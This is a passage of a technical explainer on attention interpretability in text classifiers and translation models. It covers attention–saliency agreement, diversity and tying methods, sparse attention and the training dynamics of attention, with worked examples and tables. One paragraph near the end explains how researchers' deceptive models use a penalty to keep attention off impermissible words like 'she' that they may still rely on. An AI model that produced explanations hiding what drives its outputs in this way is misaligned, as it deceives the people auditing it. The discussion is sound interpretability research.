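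sᵢ = α₁m₁ᵢ + … + αₙmₙᵢ

In the review "pleasant, superb, overlong", the attention weights were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose that the hidden state at "pleasant" is 30% "pleasant", 60% "superb" and 10% "overlong", and that the other two each contain only their own word. The context vector is then 21% "pleasant", 62% "superb" and 17% "overlong". "Superb" contributes the most, although its position receives only 0.2 of the attention. If all three hidden states had the same mixture, the attention weights would make no difference, because a weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector.

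In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) measured the gap between the words and the hidden states at each position in a BiLSTM. They ranked the words and the hidden states separately by gradient norm and compared each ranking with attention. The table gives the mean Kendall's tau.

| Dataset | Attention and gradients of words | Attention and gradients of hidden states |
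|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| SST | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The high correlation with hidden states is partly a matter of arithmetic. In the simple classifier, the gradient of the weighted sum with respect to hᵢ is

αᵢ (w + (zᵢ − z̄)gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the attention score and z̄ is the weighted sum. The first term is the effect of the hidden state's content, and the second is the hidden state's effect on the attention weights. Both contain αᵢ, as the averaging encoder's gradients do. The large drop from hidden states to words is more informative, because only the encoder lies between them.

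Meister and colleagues also measured how evenly the words of a text influence each hidden state. They took the entropy of the words' gradients and divided it by its maximum, so 0 means one word has all the influence and 1 means all words have equal influence. The average was 0.71 on IMDB, 0.75 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.93 on SST. In a 19-word sentence, 0.93 corresponds to equal influence from about 15 words. Gradients measure only the response to small changes, but when influence is this broad, it is hard to interpret the attention weight on a position as a weight on the word there.

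Another experiment by Meister and colleagues suggests that encoders can rearrange this information during training. They pushed attention far from a base model's, either by keeping the model's other parameters and changing only the attention or by training a new model. On IMDB, both methods reached a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.67, close to the maximum. Accuracy fell to 76% with the old parameters, but the new model matched the base model's 90%. They infer that the new encoder had moved information to the positions that now received attention.

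### Training the hidden states to differ

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, by Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, proposes a measure of how similar the hidden states of a text are, called conicity:

conicity = (cos(h₁, h̄) + … + cos(hₙ, h̄)) / n

Here h̄ is the unweighted average of the hidden states, and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If all the hidden states point the same way, conicity is 1. If they are equally long and all at right angles to each other, conicity is 1/√n, which is 0.23 for 19 words and 0.02 for 1,858. Mohankumar and colleagues found conicity between 0.43 and 0.77 for ordinary LSTMs, and between 0.02 and 0.30 for vectors with random directions.

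They argue that any average of vectors in a narrow cone also lies in that cone, so very different attention weights produce similar context vectors. This explains why shuffling the weights often has little effect, but the weights can still matter when conicity is high. A component that all the hidden states share adds the same constant to every position's score, and the remaining differences between scores may be large. On bAbI 1, for instance, conicity was slightly higher than on Yelp, yet in question answering the plain LSTM's prediction changed quickly when they deleted the most attended hidden states.

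They tried two ways to make the hidden states less alike. The orthogonal LSTM removes from each new hidden state the part that points in the average direction of the earlier ones. If that direction is (1, 0) and the new state is (3, 1), the state becomes (0, 1). The diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary LSTM formulas and adds λ times the conicity to the training loss, where λ is 0.5 for most datasets.

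The table shows accuracy in percent for some of their datasets. The model without context processes each word separately. The last two columns show the correlation between attention and gradients, which they measured only for the plain and diversity LSTMs. QQP contains pairs of questions, and the task is to decide whether the two questions mean the same thing.

| Dataset | Plain LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | No context | Correlation, plain | Correlation, diversity |
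|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| IMDB | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Amazon | 93.7 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 87.9 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Diabetes | 92.3 | 92.0 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| SNLI | 78.2 | 77.0 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| QQP | 78.7 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 77.8 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| bAbI 1 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 42.0 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| bAbI 2 | 40.1 | 40.2 | 56.1 | 33.2 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
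| CNN | 63.1 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 37.4 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Diversity training raised the correlation on 13 of 14 datasets, from 0.54 to 0.76 on average, and lowered it on SNLI. It cut conicity by at least 70% on every dataset. Accuracy usually changed little, but on CNN it fell by almost five points with diversity training and almost nine with the orthogonal LSTM.

These are Pearson correlations, which compare the sizes of the scores rather than their ranks, so the largest weights count most. Mohankumar and colleagues avoided Kendall's tau because the order of unimportant words adds noise to it. On 20 Newsgroups, the plain LSTM had a Pearson correlation of 0.72, whereas Jain and Wallace had reported a tau of only 0.08 to 0.13. Jain and Wallace's encoder read the text in both directions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that much of the disagreement found in 2019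 was about words with little influence.

On SST and IMDB, the diversity LSTM was about as accurate as the model without context. It may have raised the correlation there by ignoring context, and so come to resemble the averaging encoder, whose attention agrees with saliency largely because of arithmetic. The bAbI 1 result is better evidence for the method. A model without context answers only 42% of those questions correctly, so the diversity LSTM must combine information from several words, and its attention still had a correlation of 0.91 with gradients.

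Other tests also favoured diversity training. On Yelp, punctuation made up 11% of the text but received 28.6% of the plain LSTM's attention, compared with 3.1% of the diversity LSTM's. One would expect the plain LSTM's high share if it stored summaries of the text at punctuation marks. When 15 computer science graduates compared the two models' heat maps, they preferred those from the diversity LSTM in 62% of SNLI examples and 99% of bAbI 1 examples. Their preference shows that these heat maps are more plausible. The evidence on faithfulness is that the diversity LSTM's predictions changed faster when the researchers deleted the most attended hidden states.

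### Tying hidden states to their words

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, looked to the training loss to explain why encoders mix information across word positions. A classifier's loss depends only on how well it predicts the correct class, so it doesn't push the encoder to preserve a word's content at its own position. They tried several ways to encourage a BiLSTM to preserve it.

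One was to append each word's embedding eᵢ to its hidden state. Another, which they call tying, adds a penalty for the distance between the two:

penalty = (δ/n)(‖h₁ − e₁‖² + … + ‖hₙ − eₙ‖²)

The number δ sets the strength of the penalty. In a third version, the model also had to predict words that the researchers hid from it. The table gives F1 scores in percent and, in brackets, the points lost after shuffling the attention weights.

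| Dataset | Ordinary BiLSTM | Embedding appended | Tying | Predicting hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (5.0) | 83.7 (4.7) | 83.5 (18.0) | 82.8 (15.6) |
| IMDB | 88.3 (13.4) | 88.3 (14.0) | 87.1 (43.3) | 87.5 (26.5) |
| AG News | 95.9 (3.9) | 95.9 (2.6) | 95.0 (14.6) | 95.2 (6.6) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (14.1) | 91.3 (28.2) | 91.4 (43.2) | 91.5 (66.0) |
| Anemia | 92.4 (22.4) | 92.8 (22.2) | 91.3 (27.6) | 89.7 (37.7) |

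Tying made the predictions depend much more on the attention weights and lowered F1 by about one point at most. Appending the embedding had little effect except on 20 Newsgroups, presumably because the classifier could ignore the added numbers. So a hidden state can contain all the information about its word without the model using it.

Tutek and Šnajder also calculated the probability the model would give its predicted class if all the attention were on one position. In the simple classifier this is σ(zᵢ) for a positive prediction, which is 0.5 for a neutral word. For AG News, the average over all positions in correctly classified texts was 0.89 in the ordinary model and 0.62 with tying. Almost any hidden state in the ordinary model was enough to classify the article, which explains why moving the attention rarely mattered. With tying, most positions were close to neutral, so the output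 depended on attending to the few that were not.

The large losses in F1 may exaggerate this dependence. When most position scores are near zero, replacing the weights brings every text close to the class boundary, and a small bias can then push them all to one side. In one of the Anemia models with tying, uniform weights reduced F1 from 91 to 0, meaning the model no longer identified any positive cases.

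A preliminary experiment with deeper encoders supports the mixing explanation. On IMDB, shuffling lowered the ordinary model's score by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. Each added layer can further spread information across positions.

Tutek and Šnajder think it counts in attention's favour when the output is sensitive to the weights, because fewer alternative heat maps then give the same output. They don't claim that tying is enough to make an explanation faithful, and they didn't test whether it brings attention closer to gradients. Their results are stronger evidence against the objection that attention weights are interchangeable than against the objection that attention disagrees with saliency.

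### Sparse attention

Softmax gives every position some weight, so a heat map never excludes a word completely. Sparsemax, an alternative, subtracts the same number from every attention score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the weights sum to 1. Softmax turns the scores 1.95, 0.69 and 0 into weights of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while sparsemax turns them into 1, 0 and 0. Several researchers had hoped that such weights would reduce an explanation to a few decisive words.

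Meister and colleagues found no good evidence for this. With sparsemax, the BiLSTM's hidden states were about as mixed as before, with an average entropy of 0.72 on IMDB and 0.91 on SST. A zero weight excludes a hidden state, but the word at that position can still influence the output through the other hidden states.

They report that attention agreed less with gradients as they made it sparser, but this trend comes from IMDB, where replacing softmax with sparsemax lowered the BiLSTM's tau from 0.36 to 0.31. On 20 Newsgroups tau hardly changed, and on SST it rose from 0.25 to 0.45. For a recurrent encoder, then, sparsity can raise or lower agreement, so it is not a reliable way to improve it. The transformers they tested showed less agreement with sparsemax on all three datasets.

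Meister and colleagues also write that sparser attention spread the influence on the output over more words. This is doubtful, because in the correlations they print, greater sparsity went with lower entropy, which would mean that the influence became more concentrated. They also mention a contrary result by Treviso and Martins, who found that sparsity made attention more useful for explaining a model.

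Sparse attention has since had some success in small transformers. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two transformers that add two-digit numbers. Both predict the sums correctly, but the ordinary one spreads its attention widely. In its first layer, the sparse one attends to the digits it has to add, and in its second, it attends to the carried digit if there is one. A transformer's first layer attends to embeddings that other words have not yet influenced, so a sparse pattern there points to particular inputs. In a recurrent classifier, the encoder has already mixed information from different words before the attention step.

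### Conditions for agreement

In the table, "dependence" means how much the output changes when the attention weights change, and "correlation" means agreement between attention and gradients of the input words.

| Condition | Expected agreement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each hidden state contains only its own word | High correlation, largely by arithmetic | Tau of 0.48 to 0.84 with Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder |
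| Ordinary LSTM, one text | Modest correlation and often weak dependence, with exceptions such as Diabetes | Tau below 0.5 in Jain and Wallace's results; uniform weights at test time cost 1 to 8 points in those of Vashishth and colleagues |
| Ordinary LSTM, two texts | Strong dependence, but no higher correlation | Accuracy near chance on SNLI without learned weights (Vashishth and colleagues); tau of 0.17 to 0.42 (Jain and Wallace) |
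| Translation, content words | Strong dependence; correlation not measured | 21% survived at least one of three replacements (Moradi and colleagues) |
| Translation, function words | Weaker dependence; correlation not measured | 68% survived at least one of three replacements (Moradi and colleagues) |
| LSTM trained to have dissimilar hidden states | Higher correlation and stronger dependence | Pearson correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.76 on average (*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*) |
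| Hidden states tied to their words | Stronger dependence; correlation not measured | Loss from shuffling rose from 13 to 43 points on IMDB (Tutek and Šnajder) |
| Sparse attention over an ordinary LSTM | No reliable gain in correlation | Tau fell on IMDB, hardly changed on 20 Newsgroups and rose on SST (Meister and colleagues) |

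## How training leads attention to informative words: the two-stage account of 2020 and 2021

A low loss does not determine where a model attends, so the usual match between attention and saliency must come from how training proceeds. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, studied this process for classifiers, and Snell and colleagues studied it for translation models. Their accounts largely agree. Attention weights are nearly uniform when training starts, and under these weights the model learns which output each word stands for. Some words then become better evidence than others, and attention moves to them because this lowers the loss.

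### A classifier with two words

The smallest example has a vocabulary of two words, 0 and 1, and two training texts. The text "0 0" is negative and the text "0 1" is positive, so word 1 is the keyword. The classifier has a score for each word, b₀ and b₁, and a number p, which is the attention weight on word 1 when both words occur. Word 0 then gets 1 − p, and in the text "0 0" it gets all the attention. The classifier's outputs are

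output for "0 0" = b₀

output for "0 1" = (1 − p)b₀ + pb₁

Training should lower the output for "0 0" and raise the output for "0 1", so a simple loss is the difference between them:

loss = b₀ − (1 − p)b₀ − pb₁ = p(b₀ − b₁)

If gradient descent takes very small steps, each number changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss:

rate of b₀ = −p

rate of b₁ = p

rate of p = b₁ − b₀

Let both scores start at 0 and p at 0.5. The scores start to separate at once, because their rates are −0.5 and 0.5. The attention weight does not move at first, because its rate is the difference between the scores, which is still zero. With t for training time, the solution is

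p = 0.5 cosh(1.414t)

b₁ − b₀ = 0.707 sinh(1.414t)

Here cosh(x) is (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2, sinh(x) is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2, and 1.414 is the square root of 2.

| Training time | Difference between the scores | Attention on the keyword |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.505 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.532 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.630 |
| 0.93 | 1.22 | 1.000 |

For small t, the difference between the scores is about t, while attention has risen by only about t²/2. That is the sense in which the classifier learns the words first and the attention second. The stages overlap, and no moment separates them. (The formula lets p rise above 1 after t = 0.93. A softmax would keep it below 1.)

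A classifier can reach the same loss whether or not it concentrates attention on the keyword. If it attends equally to both words (p = 0.5), with b₀ = −K and b₁ = 3K, its outputs are −K and K and its loss is −2K, which can be made arbitrarily low by increasing K. If it attends only to the keyword (p = 1), with b₀ = −K and b₁ = K, the outputs and loss are the same. Gradient descent shifts attention toward the keyword because it increases p whenever b₁ exceeds b₀.

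This depends on the starting values. Suppose b₀ is 10 and b₁ is −10, so the classifier initially treats word 0 as the keyword. Then p changes at a rate of −20, and attention on the real keyword falls from 0.5 to 0 by t = 0.025. The scores change at a rate of p, so each moves by less than 0.01 in that time and almost stops once the attention is gone, leaving the mistake in place. A softmax would leave the keyword a tiny weight, but correcting the mistake from such an extreme start would be very slow. Models normally start with small random numbers, which avoids the problem.

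### How position scores steer attention

The same order appears in the ordinary classifier, where the output is the sigmoid of z̄, the weighted sum of the position scores zᵢ. Let y be 1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one, and let r be the remaining error, which is 1 minus the probability of the correct class. Suppose for now that gradient descent can adjust every position score and attention score directly. For a single text, minus the slope of the loss gives the push on each:

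push on position score zᵢ = y r αᵢ

push on attention score aᵢ = y r αᵢ(zᵢ − z̄)

Training on a positive text raises the position score of every word in it, and training on a negative text lowers it. The score of a word that occurs only in positive texts therefore keeps rising, while for a word that occurs equally in both, the increases and decreases roughly cancel. This happens even when the attention weights are uniform. But the update to an attention score has a factor of zᵢ − z̄, the word's position score minus the average. This factor is zero when all the position scores are equal, so attention can't develop until they differ.

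Later theoretical work found the same order in other simple attention models. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) calculates that after one gradient step the output weights have partly learned the signal, but attention has not yet developed. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, prove for a keyword task that a single attention update must come after an update of the output layer.

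In the review "pleasant, superb, overlong", the weights were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the position scores were 1, 4 and −2, and their weighted sum was 1.3. The table shows the push on each attention score for either label.

| Word | Lead over the average | Push if the review is positive | Push if the review is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| pleasant | −0.3 | −0.045 | +0.165 |
| superb | +2.7 | +0.116 | −0.424 |
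| overlong | −3.3 | −0.071 | +0.259 |

If the label is positive, attention moves to "superb". "Pleasant" loses attention even though it is positive, because its score is below the weighted average. If the label is negative, the remaining error is much larger, and attention moves strongly away from "superb" and towards the other two words.

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives the same rule for attention trained with the usual log-probability loss. A position's attention score rises when that position helps the output more than the attention-weighted average, and falls when it helps less.

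### Words that signal a class

A real model computes its position scores and attention scores rather than setting each one freely. Sun and Lu study a classifier without an encoder, in which each word has an embedding e. The word's position score, which they call a polarity score, is wᵀe, and its attention score is vᵀe/λ. Training determines the vectors w and v, while the researcher sets the scaling factor λ in advance. Both scores depend only on the word, so they are the same in every text. The attention weight also depends on the other words in the text.

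They divide the vocabulary into positive words (found only in positive texts), negative words (found only in negative texts) and neutral words (found evenly in both). They also assume that the data are balanced and symmetric. Adding up the pushes over all of a word's occurrences then shows that, as training approaches a minimum of the loss, position scores rise for positive words, fall for negative words and change little for neutral ones.

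Training can raise the attention scores of both positive and negative words. Suppose that "dull" has a position score of −3 in a negative text whose weighted sum is −1. The difference is −2, and multiplying it by the label y = −1 gives a positive number, so training raises the word's attention score. A word gains attention when it supports the correct class more strongly than the text's average.

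Sun and Lu take the corresponding sum to be close to zero for neutral words. It should be negative once the model classifies most texts correctly, because the pushes within one text add up to zero, as in the table above. If "superb" is pushed up, the other words together must be pushed down. This strengthens their conclusion because it widens the gap between neutral words and the rest.

Sun and Lu consider the attention score a better measure of a word's importance than the attention weight because a word's score doesn't change from text to text. In one of their test sentences, "is this progress", all three words had negative attention scores, but "progress" had the least negative score and so received the largest weight. A heat map of the weights would have highlighted "progress" even though the model had learned to treat it as unimportant.

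### The scaling factor

Since one embedding produces both scores, an update meant for one also changes the other. If w and v point partly in the same direction, then when training moves the embedding of "superb" towards w to raise its position score, it also raises the word's attention score. When training moves "dull" away from w, it lowers that word's attention score. If w and v point in roughly opposite directions, the positive words lose attention instead. In both cases, positive and negative words end up with different attention scores for reasons unrelated to how useful the words are.

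This side effect is proportional to 1/λ, while the useful push on the attention score is proportional to 1/λ², so the side effect dominates when λ is large. When λ is small, the attention part of the model interferes with the position scores. Sun and Lu conclude that attention is easiest to interpret when λ is moderate.

They trained classifiers with λ from 0.001 to 10,000. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the model without an encoder and for one with an LSTM.

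| λ | SST, no encoder | IMDB, no encoder | SST, LSTM | IMDB, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 79.8 | 87.7 |
| 1 | 74.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 | 88.2 |
| 10 | 82.2 | 89.2 | 81.7 | 87.8 |
| 100 | 81.2 | 89.3 | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| 10,000 | 79.6 | 89.3 | 81.4 | 88.4 |

Without an encoder, the model did little better than guessing when λ was 0.001. Under the two-stage account, this may be because dividing the attention scores by 0.001 makes the small random differences between them a thousand times larger, so attention probably falls on one arbitrary word in each text from the start. The model would then never have the near-uniform weights that could let it learn about all the words.

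With λ at 10, positive and negative words generally had higher attention scores than neutral words on SST, IMDB and 20 Newsgroups. With λ at 100, the positive words in SST had lower attention scores than the neutral ones, yet accuracy was only one point lower. A large λ makes the weights almost uniform, and the model compensates with larger position scores. Sun and Lu restored sensible attention scores at a large λ by adding a penalty that keeps vᵀw small, but accuracy did not improve significantly. A model can therefore classify well without completing the second stage.

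They also write that a proper λ is crucial for the LSTM, but their results don't support this. The LSTM's accuracy varied by about two points on SST and about one on IMDB across the whole range of λ, probably because it can spread useful information over many hidden states.

Sun and Lu examined scores only for words that were clearly positive, negative or neutral. A word counted as positive or negative if it occurred more than five times in texts of one class and at least three times as often there as in the other. Neutral words had to be almost evenly split between the two classes. Words in between stayed in the training data.

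### Feedback between attention and embeddings

In *On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models*, Lu, Mao and Nayak (2020) independently developed a similar account and proved part of it. In their artificial task, every sentence contains one topic word, which determines the class, and m other words drawn at random from a much larger dictionary. Each word has an embedding and a separate vector for computing its attention score, so the side effect that Sun and Lu found cannot arise in the same way.

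Attention and embeddings reinforce each other in this model. The push on a word's embedding is proportional to its attention weight, so a word with more attention learns faster. As the embedding moves away from the average of the other words, the lead that drives its attention score grows as well. If all the embeddings and attention scores start near zero, the two quantities stay locked together throughout training:

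length of the topic word's embedding = √(2(a + (eᵃ − 1)/m))

Here, a is the topic word's attention score, and the length is in units that depend on the model's fixed query vector. With 20 other words, the topic word starts with 1/21 of the attention, or about 0.05. When its score reaches 1, the length is 1.47 and the weight is 0.12. When its score reaches 3, the length is 2.81 and the weight is 0.50.

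The formula does not depend on the classifier that receives the weighted average. Anything that makes the topic word's embedding longer also increases its attention. Lu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed linear classifier with linearly independent class vectors, training ends with attention on the topic word in every sentence and a loss close to zero.

They confirmed the feedback by freezing the attention scores and the embeddings in turn. Freezing the scores slowed the growth of the topic word's embedding, and freezing the embeddings initially slowed the growth of its attention score. The model that could learn both reduced its loss fastest.

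The feedback can also slow learning for a while, as in the two-word classifier with the bad start. If the topic word's random initial embedding points the wrong way, its attention score falls, which slows the correction of the embedding. In one such run, the embedding began to grow faster in the full model than in a model with frozen attention scores only after about 370 passes through the data. The embedding recovered because topic words occur much more often than the others, so their embeddings receive many more updates.

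In real text, the most frequent words are not always the most reliable evidence of the class. In the film-review data SST2, "best" occurs in 128 training examples, of which 103 are positive, and "powerful" occurs in 36, all of them positive. The embedding of "best" grew faster at first and attracted more attention. But the 25 negative examples pulled it away from the positive class, so its growth slowed and its attention score eventually fell. "Powerful" overtook it late in training. Across the data, the models of Lu and colleagues attended first to frequent words that were weak evidence of the class and later to rarer, more reliable ones. Which words receive the most attention therefore depends partly on how long training lasts.

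### The lexical probe

A classifier has two possible outputs, while a translation model may have thousands, and the word that is worth attending to changes at every step. Snell and colleagues therefore needed a measure of what the model has learned about each input word in relation to the current output word. Their lexical probe is the probability that the model would give the correct output word if it attended to one position only:

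βᵢ = N([hᵢ, s]) for the correct word

This is the usual formula for the output, with the single hidden state hᵢ in place of the weighted average. If hᵢ mainly contains information about the word at position i, the probe measures how well the model has learned to translate that word. For example, if the model has learned that "film" becomes "Film", the probe at "film" should be high when the next word to write is "Film" and low when it is "der".

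For the classifier, the probe is σ(yzᵢ). If the three-word review is positive, its value is 0.73 for "pleasant", 0.98 for "superb" and 0.12 for "overlong". The probe and Sun and Lu's polarity score contain the same information, because for a positive text

zᵢ = log(βᵢ/(1 − βᵢ))

(Snell and colleagues give this relation without the logarithm.) The probability of the correct class is then

σ(α₁ log(β₁/(1 − β₁)) + … + αₙ log(βₙ/(1 − βₙ)))

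A weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, so the classifier's loss is lowest when all the attention is on the position with the highest probe value. The claim that attention should follow the probe is exact for classification with a linear output layer, but Snell and colleagues call it a heuristic for translation.

They argue that word-translation knowledge drives the learning of attention, not the reverse. The model has no reason to attend to "film" when it writes "Film" until it has learned that "film" translates to "Film". It can learn this without any alignment, because "Film" tends to occur in translations of sentences that contain "film". The model can therefore learn the translation even under uniform attention, where every output word in a sentence receives the same average of the hidden states.

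### A model that sees only bags of words

To study this early learning, Snell and colleagues replaced the translation model with a much simpler proxy. They fixed the attention weights at 1/L for an input of L words, replaced each hidden state with the embedding of its own word, and removed the decoder state and the hidden layer of N. What remains is

p = softmax((We₁ + … + We_L)/L)

where eᵢ is the embedding of the word at position i, and W has one row for each word in the output vocabulary. The proxy can't represent word order in the input, and it predicts the same probabilities at every output position. It uses one bag of words to predict another.

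For classification, the proxy is equivalent to logistic regression on word counts divided by text length, provided the embeddings are not too short. This method is well understood, and the proxy's scores for single words are therefore keyword weights of the kind statisticians have long used.

Given only input word i, the proxy scores output word o by taking the dot product of row o of W and the embedding of i. This score, before softmax, is called a logit. Its rate of change at the start of training shows what the model learns first.

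Take one sentence pair and one output word y. Minus the slope of the loss with respect to the embedding of i is

(nᵢ/L)(W_y − the average of all rows of W, weighted by their probabilities)

where nᵢ is the number of times i occurs in the input. The embedding moves towards the row of the output word that occurred and away from the average row. To get the change in the logit for o, multiply this by row o.

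Two facts simplify the result. If the vectors start as random numbers of the right size and have many dimensions, each has a length close to 1, and any two of them are almost at right angles. The product of row o with itself is then about 1, and its product with any other row is about 0. Second, all the logits start close to zero, so each of the |O| words in the output vocabulary has a probability of 1/|O|. The change in the logit for o is therefore about

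(nᵢ/L)(1 − 1/|O|) if o is the word that occurred

(nᵢ/L)(0 − 1/|O|) if it is not

Training also updates W, and a similar calculation shows that this changes the logit by the same amount again. Summing over all sentence pairs and output words gives

initial rate of the logit = 2(C(i, o) − the mean of C(i, ·) over all output words)

Each time the word i appears in an input of L words, the count C(i, o) goes up by 1/L for every appearance of the word o in the translation. The model first learns which output words occur with i more often than the average output word does.

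Snell and colleagues state this formula for probabilities in their main text, but they derive it for logits. The formula for probabilities needs an extra factor of 1/|O|, because near the start of training softmax passes on only that fraction of a change in a logit. The factor is the same for every pair of words, so it doesn't affect which translations the model learns fastest.

### Two sentences worked through

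Suppose the training data consist of "the film", translated as "der Film", and "the dog", translated as "der Hund". Each input has two words, so every co-occurrence adds 0.5. The table gives each count, followed in brackets by the count minus its row mean.

| Input word | der | Film | Hund |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.0 (+0.33) | 0.5 (−0.17) | 0.5 (−0.17) |
| film | 0.5 (+0.17) | 0.5 (+0.17) | 0 (−0.33) |
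| dog | 0.5 (+0.17) | 0 (−0.33) | 0.5 (+0.17) |

"Film" has a raw count of 0.5 with both "the" and "film", but subtracting the row mean separates them. "The" occurs with "der" more often than with "Film", so its logit for "Film" falls, while the logit of "film" for "Film" rises.

If the initial rates, which are twice the bracketed figures, stayed constant for one unit of training time, the probes for the first sentence would be as follows.

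| Correct output | Probe at "the" | Probe at "film" |
|---|---|---|
| der | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Film | 0.21 | 0.42 |

Before training, every entry would have been 0.33. Now the model can lower its loss by attending to "the" when it outputs "der" and to "film" when it outputs "Film". It still can't determine from "film" alone whether to output "der" or "Film", but attention can start shifting toward the matching words without this ability.

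The proxy has no attention to adjust, so this second step relies on the full model. The decoder's hidden state has to differ between the first output word and the next, and the attention layer has to turn that difference into different weights. Snell and colleagues make the approximation that the model can set these weights freely.

### The link to IBM Model 1

A much older method, IBM Model 1, also starts from the count C. *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown et al., 1993) described this model, which is the first in the family of alignment algorithms that GIZA++ uses. It needs no examples of correct alignments, has a translation probability t(o|i) for each pair of words, and ignores word order.

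The method repeats two steps. It first divides the responsibility for each output word among the input words in proportion to their translation probabilities. It then adds up these shares over the whole collection and rescales them into new translation probabilities that sum to 1 for each input word. This is expectation–maximisation (EM), a general procedure for learning when part of the data is missing, in this case the alignment.

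Brown and colleagues started with all the translation probabilities equal. Each input word then gets an equal share of every output word, which is 1/L if one leaves out the "empty word" that they included for output words with no counterpart. The first table of counts is therefore exactly Snell and colleagues' C. For the sentence "the film", with the same two sentence pairs as training data, the shares develop like this:

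| Output word | Input word | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| der | the | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| der | film | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Film | the | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Film | film | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Like the attention model, IBM Model 1 starts with uniform shares, learns translations from co-occurrence, and sharpens its alignment as a result. But it divides each row of counts by its total, which removes the effect of how common an input word is. Gradient descent instead subtracts the row mean, so a word that occurs ten times as often has rates ten times as large. This is why the gradient favours "the" over "film" for "der" from the start, whereas IBM Model 1 needs a second round. The effect of frequency also fits the early lead of "best" over "powerful".

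Starting values also matter more for an attention model than for Model 1. Brown and colleagues prove that the likelihood in Model 1 has a single peak, so any starting values without zeros lead to the same solution. An attention model has no such guarantee, as the two-word classifier with the bad start shows.

Neither method can learn from counts that contain no information. The University of Notre Dame's lecture notes *Word Alignment* (2019) give an example in which the Spanish words "garcia" and "y" always occur in the same sentences. IBM Model 1 soon learns that "associates" means "asociados", but it can never distinguish "garcia" from "y". Snell and colleagues used the same weakness to design a task that should be hard for an attention model to learn, even though the model could easily represent the solution.

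Later papers extend the comparison with EM beyond recurrent models. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* treats attention weights as shares of responsibility, and the vectors that the model averages adjust to the outputs they contribute to. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) cautions that this is a way to interpret the gradients, since nobody has derived an objective that is guaranteed to improve at every step. It also reports that attention often settles early while the averaged vectors keep improving. If so, the first kind of learning starts before attention begins to learn and continues after attention has settled.

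### Why saliency follows

The account attributes the match between attention and saliency to a common cause. In the classifier without an encoder, gradient times input (with the attention weights held fixed) is αᵢ|zᵢ|, or |zᵢ|/n under uniform attention. At the end of the first stage, the most salient words are therefore those whose position scores are largest in magnitude.

The second stage uses the same scores. The push on a word's attention score is y r αᵢ(zᵢ − z̄), so attention increases most for words whose position scores strongly favour the correct class. During training, the label determines the sign of this push. The trained model computes its attention weights for a new text before it predicts a class, so it can't select only the words that support the correct one. It gives high weights to words that were useful in training for either class, which are the words with large |zᵢ|. Once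 a word has gained attention, its saliency increases again, because αᵢ is a factor in the saliency.

Suppose the model has learned the position scores 1, 4 and −2 for "pleasant, superb, overlong", but its attention is still uniform. The saliency scores are 0.33, 1.33 and 0.67. If the review is positive, training pushes attention toward "superb" and away from "overlong", with no push either way on "pleasant". Attention and saliency will agree that "superb" ranks first, but on this review alone they would disagree about the order of the other two. "Overlong" has to gain its attention from negative reviews. The account therefore supports a prediction of agreement on the most important words more strongly than one of agreement on the whole ranking.

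Snell and colleagues make a more general form of the argument for LSTM classifiers. Word-translation knowledge drives attention, and gradient saliency agrees with that knowledge, so attention and saliency correlate even though the loss doesn't include an incentive for them to do so. They supported both steps by measuring top-position agreement. The argument assumes that each hidden state mostly represents its own word, so it implies weaker agreement in models whose encoders mix words thoroughly.

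The formula for the push also shows how Pruthi and colleagues' deceptive models avoid this tendency. Their penalty adds −λαᵢ to the push on the attention score of each impermissible word, where λ here is the strength of the penalty. The ordinary push contains the remaining error r, so it shrinks as the model learns to classify correctly, but the penalty term does not depend on r. Once the model classifies well, the ordinary push toward "she" is therefore small, however useful the word is, while the penalty continues to lower its attention score.

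### When the best attention avoids the highest probe

With more than two possible outputs, the position with the highest probe may deserve no attention. Snell and colleagues construct a case with three positions and three output words, the first of which is correct. The table gives the logits the model would produce from each position alone.

| Position | Correct word | Second word | Third word | Probe |
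|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | −10 | 0.007 |

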